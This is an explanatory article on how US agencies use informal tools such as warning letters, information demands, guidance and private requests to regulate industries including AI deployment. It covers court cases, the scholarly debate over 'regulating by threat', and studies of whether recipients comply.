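# Warning letters, information demands and other informal tools in regulating AI deployment

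## What informal tools are and what the law allows

US federal agencies make binding law in two ways. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public, answers them and issues a final rule for everyone it covers. In adjudication, the agency brings a case against a particular company, holds a hearing and issues an order. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic rules for both, and a company that loses can usually ask a court to review the result.

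Informal tools are actions an agency takes, without rulemaking or a formal hearing, to change or reveal what companies do. Much of what agencies do to steer companies is informal. Officials write to a company that appears to be breaking the law, demand answers to questions, publish their own reading of a statute, or ask a company in a meeting to change what it does. These tools suit new technology because officials often have to respond before they know enough to write a rule. The law scholar Tim Wu defended regulating by threat on roughly that ground in 2011.

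Speed is a large part of the appeal of informal tools. A significant rule commonly takes more than a year to make, and a contested one can take several. Even amending a rule is slow. Judge Wilkins traced one example in *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 1994 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency, to write rules against abusive telemarketing. The FTC issued them in 1995 and tightened them in 2003 and again in August 2008, the last time to stop most recorded sales calls. The 2008 change took effect in September 2009, the same month an FTC official gave an informal opinion by letter on whether it covered a new kind of calling software.

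### Which tools bind

Several of the strongest informal tools have a basis in statute, and companies may not ignore them. Section 30166(g) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) require reports from any person "by general or special order". NHTSA used this power to issue *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which requires named companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. At 2021 rates, a company that failed to report faced a fine of up to $22,992 per violation per day, with a ceiling of $114,954,525 for a related series of violations, and the Justice Department could sue to compel an answer.

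Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions for wide-ranging studies of an industry that have no specific law enforcement purpose. When the FTC suspects a particular violation, it can send a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena. In each case the agency doesn't need to write a rule first, because Congress has already given it the power to demand this information.

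The Commerce Department has a more drastic power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers call these notices is-informed letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment. The paper identifies the same statute as the most likely basis for the June 2026 order that led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two models.

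The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls its warning letters "informal and advisory" in its procedures manual, and a recipient who does nothing has not violated an order. The same is true of guidance, requests made in private calls, and the voluntary agreements under which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the most capable AI models.

| Tool | Sender | Legal basis | Does it bind? | Penalty for ignoring it |
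|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Any agency | The statute the agency enforces; the Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretations and policy statements from notice and comment | No | None, though the agency can still enforce the statute |
| Warning letter | FDA; other agencies send similar letters | FDA's enforcement powers under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act; its manual sets the procedure | No | None for the letter itself; FDA may move to seizure, an injunction or fines |
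| 6(b) order | FTC | Section 6(b) of the FTC Act | Yes | Daily fines after a notice of default; a court can order an answer |
| Special order | NHTSA | 49 U.S.C. 30166(g) | Yes | Daily fines; a civil suit to compel an answer |
| Standing order | NHTSA | 49 U.S.C. 30166(g) | Yes, for as long as the order runs | Daily fines; a civil suit to compel reports |
| Civil investigative demand | FTC; the Justice Department in antitrust cases | Section 20 of the FTC Act; the Antitrust Civil Process Act | Yes, through a court | A court order, then contempt of court |
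| Is-informed letter | Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes | Fines or prosecution for exporting without the licence |
| Private request | Any official | None needed | No | None in law, though the official may hold other powers over the company |
| Voluntary agreement | CAISI, among others | The company's consent | Only as far as its terms do | None in statute |

A tool's legal force is a poor guide to how much it harms the recipient. FDA publishes thousands of warning letters a year, and *Can a Citizen Petition Denial Turn a Warning Letter Into Final Agency Action?* (Dickos, 2026) describes recipients who suffer serious reputational and financial harm and regulatory delays that can last for years. Recipients of a binding demand, by contrast, have a way to challenge it. Under the FTC's *Revisions to Rules of Practice*, a recipient of compulsory process can petition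 the full Commission to narrow or cancel it. The Commission has 40 days to rule, and the company's remaining time to comply is paused while the petition is pending.

### The ten-recipient threshold

The main procedural limit on information demands is the Paperwork Reduction Act. An agency generally needs clearance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it puts identical questions to "ten or more persons", a statutory phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information*. OMB counts recipients over twelve months, according to its guide *Do I need clearance?*, and treats voluntary requests the same as compulsory ones. An agency would therefore need clearance to send even a voluntary questionnaire to a dozen AI companies.

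To get clearance, an agency publishes its planned questions for 60 days of comment, revises them, publishes them again for 30 days, and sends the package to the budget office, whose review typically takes up to 60 days. Most agencies allow six to nine months for the whole process, according to the same office's *PRA approval process*. An emergency route can be very quick, but the approval lasts six months at most, according to the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *PRA Related FAQs*.

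Section 3518 of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* exempts an agency's action or investigation "against specific individuals or entities" from the requirement, and separately exempts the FTC's civil investigative demands. The Act still applies to general investigations of a category of companies or an entire industry. An agency investigating twenty named companies for breaking the law can therefore question all of them without clearance, while an agency that only wants to learn how their industry works has to seek clearance or cut the list to nine. A 6(b) study has no particular suspect by design, so it falls under the requirement.

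The FTC's recent studies of technology companies have stayed below the threshold. In February 2020 it sent orders to five large firms about past acquisitions, as the International Competition Network's *Market Studies Information Store* (2020) records. In September 2025 it sent orders about chatbots and children to seven companies, two of which, Instagram and Meta, belong to the same group. When the FTC has wanted to question more companies, it has gone through the clearance process. It did this for orders to up to 15 e-cigarette companies a year, in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2016), and for orders to owners of more than 1,000 rental homes, in a 2025 notice of the same title. Its annual tobacco study crossed the threshold as a side effect of a change meant to keep any affiliate's data from going missing. The FTC started addressing its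 questions to each manufacturer's ultimate parent company, which raised the number of separately incorporated companies that had to provide data.

The FTC may not have picked five or seven companies in order to avoid the budget office, since the biggest companies are the obvious ones to study anyway. But adding a tenth recipient can delay a study by half a year or more, which pushes agencies towards a short list of well-known companies. Smaller companies avoid the expense of answering, and the agency learns less about them. The budget office also cautions that a request to fewer than ten recipients may still need clearance if they make up all or most of an industry. That could matter for frontier AI, where few companies build the leading models.

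### Why companies can rarely challenge a letter

A company that thinks an agency has misread the law in a warning or advice letter usually cannot challenge the letter in court. The Administrative Procedure Act allows challenges only to "final agency action". The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and also either settles someone's rights or obligations or carries legal consequences.

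The leading case on warning letters concerns ear candles, hollow tubes of waxed fabric that are placed in the ear and lit at the other end. In February 2010 FDA wrote to fifteen makers and distributors, asking them to stop selling the candles. It considered them unapproved medical devices and cited reports of burns and ruptured eardrums. Several companies sued, arguing that the letters effectively outlawed their product. In *Holistic Candlers and Consumers Association v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012), Judge Garland, writing for the D.C. Circuit, accepted that the manufacturers had standing but ruled against them because the letters met neither condition for final agency action. FDA had written only that a failure to correct the problem "may" lead to action, and had offered to evaluate whatever the companies sent in. Its manual leaves it free to do nothing further. The makers also feared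 the cost of defending themselves later, but the court held that this was a practical consequence of the letters, not a legal one.

Six years later the same court applied the test to a dispute over soundboard software, which lets a telemarketer play recorded clips instead of speaking. In 2009 the FTC official Lois Greisman had told the company Call Assistant that, in the staff's view, the ban on recorded calls did not apply to calls made with its software. She relied on the company's statement that a live agent heard every word and controlled the conversation throughout. The Commission itself had not reviewed or approved her answer. Complaints then accumulated, and FTC staff found that some agents were running several calls at once. In November 2016 Greisman withdrew the letter and gave the industry six months to adjust. A trade association sued, arguing that the FTC had in effect changed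 its rule without notice and comment.

The D.C. Circuit dismissed that case too, with Judge Millett dissenting, because the letter expressed the opinion of staff, did not bind the Commission, and the association could have asked the Commission for an opinion. The district judge had ruled that the letter was final after such extensive staff work, but also that the FTC did not need notice and comment to issue it. An industry representative had told FTC staff that no call centre would use soundboard if each agent could handle only one call at a time, because the software would not pay for itself. The letter could therefore threaten the product's whole market even though it bound nobody, and the association had no immediate way to have a judge decide whether FTC staff had read the rule correctly.

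A company may be able to challenge a warning letter in court by first asking the agency to rescind it. Hybrid Pharma, a drug company, received FDA warning letters in 2018 and 2022 and filed a citizen petition, a formal request to the agency, to have them rescinded. FDA refused. On 29 January 2026 a federal district court in Florida held that the refusal allowed the company to challenge the letters themselves, the first such ruling, according to Dickos. This route is slow because FDA takes a long time to answer petitions, and Hybrid Pharma had to sue once just to get an answer. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, which may decide that a refused petition lets a company challenge only the refusal.

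### Persuasion and coercion

The First Amendment limits informal pressure whether or not it takes the form of a final decision. Officials may argue, criticise and ask, but they may not threaten a company to punish or suppress speech.

The rule dates from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* recounts that a Rhode Island commission had pressed book distributors to drop titles it found objectionable. Although the commission had no power to impose legal penalties, the Supreme Court ruled against it because the distributor in the case reasonably took the commission's requests as threats, so its compliance was not voluntary.

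The Supreme Court returned to the point in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. According to the complaint by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and offered to go easy on unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Two months later Vullo sent guidance letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their ties to the NRA. A unanimous Court held that a plaintiff has a case if the official's conduct, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges look at the official's authority, the wording of the communications and how the recipient reacted. The ruling came at an early stage, when courts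 assume the complaint is true, so the Court did not find that Vullo had done these things.

*Vullo* matters for all these tools because part of the alleged pressure came through guidance, the mildest tool in the table. A document with no legal force can help establish a constitutional violation when its author can also investigate and fine. The protection covers only attempts to suppress speech, so a company that an official pressures over a vehicle's braking software has no obvious claim under it.

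The line between persuading and coercing is also hard to apply. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) argues that it is partly fictitious, since an official's words always carry the weight of the office, and that courts can draw it only when a lawsuit makes the private messages public. Such lawsuits are rare, because internet companies have little reason to go to court over their users' speech and the users seldom know what officials asked for. Álvarez Ugarte sorted 92 events from 2021 described by a district judge in *Missouri v. Biden*, a case about White House pressure on social media companies over Covid-19 posts. Of these, 67 were private emails, calls or meetings. The sample comes from a lawsuit about private pressure, so it probably overstates the private share, and critics have called the judge's account of the facts misleading. The Supreme Court found the same record too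 thin to support the claims. Álvarez Ugarte proposes requiring officials to keep records of their contacts with companies and publish them regularly.

### Speed, consistency and fairness

Three measures allow a comparison between tools as different as a published warning letter and a private call.

Speed is the number of days from the trigger (the accident, complaint or product launch that prompted the agency to act) to each of three later points: the letter or order, a change in the product, and the resolution of the matter. These intervals can differ widely. FDA dated its ear-candle letters 17 February 2010, and one company met FDA officials 37 days later but never sent a written response. When the D.C. Circuit ruled, 685 days after the letters, FDA had taken no enforcement action against the companies that sued. Triggers can also be hard to date. The soundboard complaints built up over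 years before the FTC staff changed their minds, so no single day was the trigger.

An agency is consistent if it treats like cases alike, across companies and over time. The NRA alleged inconsistency across companies, claiming that the New York State Bar Association and other groups offered their members similar insurance but that Vullo agreed to pursue only the Lloyd's syndicates that served the NRA. The FTC's two soundboard letters look inconsistent over time because the same official gave opposite answers seven years apart, but much of the difference lies in the facts. The 2009 answer relied on Call Assistant's description of how agents used the software, and by 2016 the staff had evidence that the description was wrong. A reversal counts against an agency only to the extent that the circumstances stayed the same.

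Fairness across firm sizes depends on which firms the agency picks and how much of a burden it is for them to answer. The Paperwork Reduction Act threshold affects the choice of firms and tends to spare small companies, but the burden of answering tends to fall hardest on them. NHTSA's 2021 order went to General Motors and Apple and also to start-ups such as comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance add-ons. All of them had to report a serious crash within one calendar day of learning of it and file every month even when they had nothing to report. A carmaker with a legal department can absorb that work, but a company with a few dozen engineers has to take someone off the product to do it.

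## The argument over regulating by threat, 2011 to 2020

In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argued that agency threats are the better way to regulate some industries, though legal scholars mostly treat them as a sign that rulemaking has broken down. In 2014, Jerry Brito, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, replied that the idea was dangerous, and the law professor Nathan Cortez replied that it tended to leave weak regulation in place for too long. All three based their arguments on a handful of cases. Interviews and checks of company websites have since provided some evidence on whether companies do what agencies ask.

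### Wu's case for threats

Wu defined a threat as a statement warning that an agency may act over something a company is doing or plans to do. Warning letters count, as do official speeches, interpretations of a law and private meetings. Studies and general guidelines don't count, because agencies don't use them to tell anyone in particular to change course. Agencies make some threats privately to one company, through a letter or a meeting, and others publicly to a whole industry.

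Wu's example of a private threat was a set of FTC letters about clothing sold as bamboo, which the agency believed was really rayon, an artificial fibre. His example of a public threat was a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet networks. Powell told broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' right to reach the applications of their choice. Although the FCC had no rule requiring this, its enforcement staff opened an investigation of Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. In less than a month, Madison River signed a settlement in which it paid $15,000 and promised to follow the principles in Powell's speech, without admitting wrongdoing.

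Lawyers usually ask whether a court would enforce such statements, but Wu assumed that no court would and asked when an agency should still choose them over binding rules. Wu's answer depended on how much officials can know. When a technology or business model is new, a rule is based on poor information, may stay in force for years, and leaves everyone waiting while courts decide whether it stands. If the agency does nothing, the industry settles its habits and business models before the public has any say. A threat seemed to Wu to avoid both problems. Officials can issue one quickly and withdraw it if it proves unnecessary, and a company that disagrees can refuse to comply and see whether the agency acts. Wu thought a letter could be useful even before the agency knew the facts, since it might stop the activity in the meantime.

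The same reasoning counts against threats in settled industries, where officials can learn the facts and write a rule that lasts. Wu also listed situations in which a threat is presumptively abusive, such as when an agency uses one to get around explicit limits set by Congress. He conceded that the approach relies on "faith that agencies will be good proxies for the public's interest".

### Brito's reply

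Brito, in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014), went back to Wu's examples and found that neither fitted the theory well. The FTC charged four clothing makers in August 2009, settled with three of them, and sent its bamboo letters to 78 retailers only in January 2010, whereas Wu had written that the letters led to enforcement. Because the agency had already built cases about the same kind of fabric, the letters were an easy way to pass a known point down the supply chain, which is sensible but has little to do with uncertainty. The evidence about individual retailers was thinner, and in the letters FTC staff said only that they were concerned the clothes might be rayon.

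The FCC example did not meet one of Wu's own conditions. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC had no authority over how the cable company Comcast managed its internet traffic, and threw out the policy statement the agency had based on Powell's speech. Madison River had therefore agreed to principles that the FCC probably could not have imposed on it.

Brito's main objection was that Wu offered a false choice. An agency that lacks facts can gather them through a public notice of inquiry, a workshop or a staff investigation, and it can use emergency rulemaking if it cannot wait. The FCC published a notice of inquiry on internet rules in 2007, three years after the speech, and Brito saw no reason it couldn't have come first. This is a good answer to the claim that threats are the only option, but fact-finding is slower and harder on companies than Brito allowed. An agency that wants to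 put the same questions to ten or more companies usually has to spend months getting clearance. An information demand alone can also end a product, as when the start-up comma.ai cancelled its first driver-assistance device in 2016 after NHTSA ordered it to answer questions.

The two also disagreed about what officials can know. Wu had cited the economist Friedrich Hayek on the danger of making rules from guesses about the future. Brito replied that threats based on the same guesses carry the same danger. If mistaken threats do less harm than mistaken rules, agencies may make more of them. Ignoring a threat can also hurt a company. Brito noted that FDA had in some cases advised government purchasers to avoid a company until it had dealt with a warning letter, and the federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs. Wu gave no evidence that agencies take back bad threats,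 and Brito suspected that officials would rather protect their reputations. FDA's refusal to rescind its letters to the drug company Hybrid Pharma fits that suspicion, but it is only one case.

Brito's underlying complaint was about accountability. A proposed rule goes out for public comment, and a significant one from an executive agency also goes through White House review under a 1993 order that requires the agency to identify the market problem the rule would fix. A threat skips these steps, so Brito saw no limit on what officials might demand. Wu had ended with a joke comparing regulators to Don Corleone in *The Godfather*. Brito took the comparison seriously and likened Powell's speech and the Madison River case to a protection racket, in which burning one shop persuades the other shopkeepers on the street to pay.

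Brito's own example was Buckyballs, sets of small, powerful magnets sold as a desk toy. Two friends in Brooklyn started the business in 2009 with $2,000. They labeled the magnets for ages 13 and up, but that August a new safety standard barred such magnets from toys for anyone under 14. Children were swallowing the magnets and suffering blocked intestines. After the Consumer Product Safety Commission contacted the company in March 2010, it changed its labels and voluntarily recalled the magnets. In December 2012 it said it would stop selling them, and Brito blamed the Commission's threats. The case shows that pressure from an agency can do a small company great harm. It is weaker evidence for requiring formal procedure, because the injuries were real and a rule against the magnets would also have ended the business.

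Settling the dispute would require data on how often agencies' early guesses turn out wrong and how quickly officials withdraw the wrong ones, which neither author measured. FDA publishes its warning letters and many of the closeout letters that end a matter, so a researcher could at least count how many warning letters the agency later resolved, dropped or contradicted.

### When a soft start hardens

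In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) accepted that officials facing a new technology might begin with threats, but argued that a mild first response can become a weak default that the agency never replaces. Staff move on and companies build their products around the existing policy. In Cortez's account, it then usually takes a tragedy or some other massive failure to reopen the question.

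Cortez's main case was FDA's handling of computerised medical devices. About twenty-five years earlier, when software began to appear in medical equipment, the agency had relied on non-binding statements much like those Wu recommended. It was still relying on them after computers had transformed medicine, when Cortez judged them stale and counterproductive. The FCC also began with threats about the internet, but it followed them with enforcement and binding rules. Cortez concluded that agencies should use threats only briefly, before moving to something binding, and that officials who fear acting too early can experiment with the timing of a rule or with other ways of enforcing it.

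The FCC is a weaker example than this suggests. Six years passed between Powell's speech and the 2010 rules, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the most important of those rules in January 2014. FDA had much firmer authority over medical devices but used little of it, so the agencies may have differed more because of their leaders' priorities than because of their choice of tool. A binding software rule from the late 1980s would have been harder to amend than the guidance, and it is hard to know whether it would have held up any better.

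FDA's weak default lasted about three decades, but the agency did eventually change course. Cortez's *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* (2019) described new programmes that moved some scrutiny from before a product's sale to afterwards, and from individual products to the companies that make them.

### Which companies feel bound by guidance

Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, found evidence for both Brito's fear that informal statements bind companies too tightly and Cortez's fear that they bind too loosely. Parrillo studied guidance for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, and interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017. About half worked in industry and a quarter were career agency officials, with most of the rest from non-profit groups and unions. *Federal Agency Guidance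 and the Power to Bind* (2019) concluded that companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance that the law treats as optional. The strength of that pressure depends on the regulatory system, and Parrillo identified four features that produce it.

The most obvious feature is a requirement for advance approval. A company that needs a permit or a product clearance, and loses money with every month of delay, will do whatever the agency seems to want. Frequent inspection has a similar effect. A bank under constant examination knows it will break some rule sooner or later and wants the examiners' goodwill when that happens. Many large firms also employ compliance officers, whose training and careers give them reasons to stay on good terms with the regulator. The last feature is the threat of enforcement, which grows with the chance of detection, the cost of defending a case whatever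 its result, the odds of losing and the size of the penalty. Hospitals that break the rules of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, can lose access to its payments. Few can afford to contest an accusation, so they follow the guidance.

All of this can happen without any official intending to coerce. Parrillo was arguing here against an influential 1992 article by the law professor Robert Anthony, who thought that agencies often set out to bind companies while pretending otherwise. The finding also weakens Brito's comparison with gangsters, because companies will obey even a tentative opinion from well-meaning officials who control their permits.

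Where the four features were weak, companies often took little notice. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, approves nothing in advance and has so few inspectors that, by interviewees' estimates, it visits an employer on average once every 70 to 140 years. Its fines were often only $3,000 to $5,000. John Newquist, a former OSHA official, said the average builder or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all".

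The FTC's consumer-protection work had similar limits. David Vladeck, who used to run that work, recalled that the agency sued about 25 debt-settlement companies for deceiving customers, proving each violation separately, while many others carried on. The practice collapsed only after the FTC issued a binding rule that made cases quick to win. Vladeck also thought that guidance could not raise standards among reputable companies, because the FTC could usually win only against firms that fell below standards the industry already accepted. This is a problem for Wu's argument, because the FTC is among the agencies that rely on letters most and a new industry has few accepted standards.

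In workplace safety, a firm's response to guidance depended heavily on its size. Frank White, a former deputy head of OSHA who advised Fortune 100 companies, said that guidance had a profound influence on them. He said that a full-time safety specialist was rare in a firm with fewer than 500 to 1,000 employees. Large companies followed guidance partly because they had specialists to read it, though those specialists sometimes knew enough to reject it. In consumer finance, the divide was between roughly 150 large banks, which read guidance and usually acted on it, and more than 15,000 lenders, debt collectors and other firms without a bank charter. A former senior official said that firms in the second group often "hope the agency will never find them".

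Many AI start-ups resemble the second group because they sell products that need no approval and they face no inspections. If Parrillo is right, guidance should have little effect on them, while a start-up that needs FDA clearance for its diagnostic software would have strong reason to follow it.

Parrillo also found that officials often refuse to make exceptions to guidance that is supposed to be flexible, partly because they are under pressure to be consistent. When one company gets an exception, its competitors complain, journalists and members of Congress suspect favouritism, and other companies ask for the same treatment. Parrillo preferred that agencies write down their reason for every exception and apply it to everyone in the same position, but that takes staff time, which busy programmes lack. The pressure to be consistent works against the arbitrary treatment that Brito feared,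 at least where guidance is public and competitors can see which companies get exceptions.

Guidance can also promise leniency, which companies need no pressure to accept. This may harm the people a law protects, who seldom take part in the individual cases where someone could ask the agency to be stricter. Cortez's account of medical software shows how long such leniency can last.

The interviews have two main weaknesses. Parrillo began with people connected to the Administrative Conference and asked each of them to suggest others. This is a good way to find experts, but 58 of the 100 interviewees outside government were former agency officials, and companies that never deal with Washington appear only through other people's descriptions. The study also records what people said about compliance without measuring it, and several of those asked about OSHA said that nobody had the data.

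### Whether warning letters change conduct

Warning letters are easier to test than guidance, because FDA publishes the recipients' names and anyone can check whether a company did what FDA asked, but few researchers have done so. FDA staff noted in *An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters* (Jung, Swann and colleagues, 2021) that little work existed on whether people who run clinical trials continue to do so after receiving a letter about serious violations.

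Tobacco sellers are among the most closely studied recipients of warning letters. Apollonio, Dennehy and colleagues (2024), in *An Observational Study of Regulatory Violations Related to Online Tobacco Product Marketing*, randomly sampled 100 of the 428 letters that FDA's tobacco centre sent in 2020 and 2021. After removing repeats they had 89 retailers, mostly sellers of e-cigarettes. The letters gave each retailer 15 days to stop selling the products named. Between March and July 2022, when every retailer had had at least three months to comply, the team checked the websites of the 57 whose letters listed one. Ten had shut their sites or put them behind a password. Of the 47 still open, 20 were offering a product that FDA had told them to stop selling and 13 were not. The team could not judge the other 14, in some cases because photographs of the shelves were too blurry to read the labels.

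If closed sites count as compliant, about 40% of the 57 complied, 35% did not, and the outcome for the other quarter is unknown. An earlier study of letters sent in 2018 found that only 16.8% of online tobacco retailers had failed to correct their violations. Apollonio and colleagues interpret the difference as a decline in compliance after the pandemic began, but the two sets of letters required different changes. Nearly all the 2018 letters concerned selling or marketing e-cigarettes to minors, which a shop can often fix by changing a page or adding an age check. Most of the later letters concerned products that had no FDA authorisation, so complying meant giving up the product.

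A smaller study suggests that a letter's wording and deadline may matter. Shover and Humphreys (2020), in *Debunking Cannabidiol as a Treatment for COVID-19*, examined how companies selling cannabidiol (CBD), a cannabis compound, responded to FDA letters. In 2019 and 2020 FDA sent 18 letters about medical claims for CBD, asking for a reply within 15 days. By the end of April 2020, half the recipients were still making such claims without a disclaimer. In March and April 2020 the agency also sent stronger letters about Covid-19 cures, demanding corrections within 48 hours. Eight of the recipients sold CBD, and six of those eight had removed the Covid claims or added a clear disclaimer.

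With so few companies, a gap that wide would arise by chance more than one time in five even if the two kinds of letter worked equally well. The Covid letters also went out in a national emergency, when companies had other reasons to be careful. Still, some recipients read their letters narrowly. About half of those warned over Covid-19 went on making other medical claims. Curaleaf, a cannabis company, removed claims from the website that FDA had cited but left similar ones on its other sites. Three companies that had received letters in 2019 had since started advertising CBD for Covid-19 or immunity. Shover and Humphreys proposed that FDA announce one top priority and then pursue every violation by any company that ignored it, as some police forces do with gun violence.

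The FTC says recipients of its warning letters "overwhelmingly" move quickly to fix the problem, but it gives no figures. The FDA studies suggest treating that claim with caution, though FTC letters may well be more effective because they often concern only a few sentences of advertising.

Neither the tobacco nor the CBD study had a control group. Some sellers drop a product or a claim on their own, so measuring a letter's effect requires comparing recipients with similar companies that broke the same rule but received no letter. An agency with a backlog could set up this comparison at little expense by sending its letters in random order. Both studies also looked only at websites, so they could not detect sales made in other ways.

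Neither study sorted companies by size. The closest evidence is research, cited by Parrillo, on OSHA inspections between 1998 and 2005. Manufacturers that OSHA penalised had fewer injuries afterwards, but the effect disappeared among those with more than 250 employees. Inspections with fines are a much stronger tool than letters, so the result may not apply to letters. If it does, smaller companies may ignore general guidance but respond when an agency deals with them directly.

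### Presidential orders and the AI soft-law count

In October 2019 President Trump responded to the complaint that agencies were making law through guidance by signing two executive orders. Order 13891 required agencies to write regulations on how they issue guidance and to put their guidance in searchable databases. Order 13892 barred them from treating a breach of guidance as a violation in itself. Thirty-two departments and agencies issued regulations on issuing guidance, according to *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* (2024), a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours less regulation. President Biden revoked both orders in January 2021 and told agencies to rescind the regulations. President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025, and the next month Attorney General Pam Bondi restored the Justice Department's own ban on using guidance to create binding obligations.

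Order 13892 also required an agency to give an individual company a chance to respond before taking an action with legal consequences for it, such as sending a notice of noncompliance. This requirement did not apply to a telephone request that changed nobody's legal position. Tight limits on guidance and formal notices could therefore push officials towards less visible methods, which would make it harder for competitors to see whether an agency treats them alike.

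Other writers wanted more informal regulation of new technology. Huddleston (2019), in *Disrupting Deference for Disruptive Technology*, credited it with helping products that outdated rules might have kept off the market, while noting concerns about abuse. Artificial intelligence already had a great deal of informal regulation. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant (2021), in *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, collected 634 programmes published worldwide up to 2019, defining soft law as principles, standards and codes that set expectations but that governments can't directly enforce. Only about three in ten programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing them. Companies and non-profit groups wrote many of the programmes, so this figure doesn't measure how agencies behave, and the count stops before the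 large chatbots appeared. Still, the figure suggests that most early AI principles lacked even the implied consequence that Wu thought made a threat work.

### Threats out of public view

Later work has focused less on Wu's question of when threats are justified and more on how they operate. Álvarez Ugarte proposed in 2026 that officials keep and publish records of their contacts with companies, and also rejected Wu's definition as too narrow. Wu left out guidelines, studies and reports, but Álvarez Ugarte counts them if they are part of a pattern of pressure. Álvarez Ugarte also doesn't require an official to mention a penalty, since a company can work out what a regulator might do next.

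The article sorts threats along two scales, from private to public and from informal to formal. Outsiders can easily see a public hearing but hardly ever an informal call. To find out how much a careful observer would miss, Álvarez Ugarte compiled 966 publicly visible events from 2021 and compared them with the 92 events that a court described in the lawsuit over White House pressure on social media companies. Twenty-three of the 92 were public statements, such as press conferences and policy announcements, and two were formal steps.

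The timeline shows private and public pressure working together. In July 2021 a White House official sent Facebook an angry private email demanding answers. Two days later President Biden said publicly that platforms were "killing people" by failing to deal with vaccine misinformation. The company then asked in private how to get back into the White House's good graces, and one of its executives wrote to the Surgeon General seeking to "de-escalate". Biden soon softened the remark. This suggests that a public rebuke often means private talks have stalled, so researchers who count only speeches and published letters will tend to find disputes and miss the requests that companies quietly granted.

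Álvarez Ugarte argues that social media platforms are unusually exposed to this kind of pressure because governments can take away a legal protection they depend on, which shields them from most liability for what their users post. In 2017 Senator Dianne Feinstein told them to "do something about it, or we will", referring to foreign interference in elections. Wu's theory predicts that threats belong to an industry's early years, yet officials were still threatening these companies long after they had become some of the largest in the world. How much a company could lose from a change in the law seems to explain this better than how new its technology is.

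Worry about abuse has also grown. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank often sceptical of regulation, points to warning letters that the FTC sent to Apple and the major credit-card networks during Trump's second term, and to FCC threats against broadcasters whose late-night comedians had mocked the president. The pressure on broadcasters came from the same office as Powell's 2004 speech and used the same informal power. Wu's list of abusive threats would cover that pressure, but the list has no means of enforcement, as Brito pointed out in 2014, and a court has nothing to review if a broadcaster gives in.

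## FDA warning letters to health technology companies, 2010 to 2026

FDA's published warning letters also allow single cases to be followed closely, which the studies of tobacco and CBD sellers did not do. Two of the best documented cases are those of the genetic-testing company 23andMe and the fitness-band maker WHOOP, which received letters almost twelve years apart for selling health products without FDA's permission. 23andMe withdrew the disputed part of its service for new customers within two weeks. WHOOP refused to withdraw anything, and six months later FDA relaxed the policy behind the letter.

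### How a warning letter works

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Software can qualify. Many devices need FDA's permission before sale. To get 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Act, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Some simple devices are exempt from clearance. A new kind of device is in the highest risk class by default and needs premarket approval, which requires much more evidence, unless FDA agrees to put it in a lower class through a process called de novo classification.

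A warning letter can follow an inspection, a laboratory result or a review of a company's website. Under FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024), staff consider whether the violation is serious enough to justify enforcement if the company does nothing, and whether they can reasonably expect the company to correct it promptly. For lesser violations, FDA can send an untitled letter, which carries no threat of enforcement, according to FDA's *Issuance of Untitled Letters*. A warning letter documents that the company knew about the problem, in case FDA takes action later. FDA rarely has a legal duty to warn a company before taking action, and its staff may skip the letter if a violation is flagrant, keeps recurring or could injure someone.

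FDA staff have 15 working days after an inspection to recommend a letter, and the centre responsible for the product has another 15 to decide. The device centre must agree to any letter about missing clearance or about software. The agency's lawyers also review the text. The letter goes to the company's most senior official, describes the violation and cites the sections of law. The FDA asks for a written reply, usually within 15 working days, setting out what the company has done to correct the violation and when it will finish any remaining work. It also invites a company that disagrees to explain why.

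Near the end of a warning letter, FDA warns that it may act without further notice, usually giving seizure of the goods, an injunction and civil fines as examples. These threats are less immediate than they sound because, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* points out, FDA may have to argue most such cases in court. After sending the letter, FDA posts a redacted copy and leaves it up unless the agency rescinds or amends the letter. A company can ask FDA to post its reply as well.

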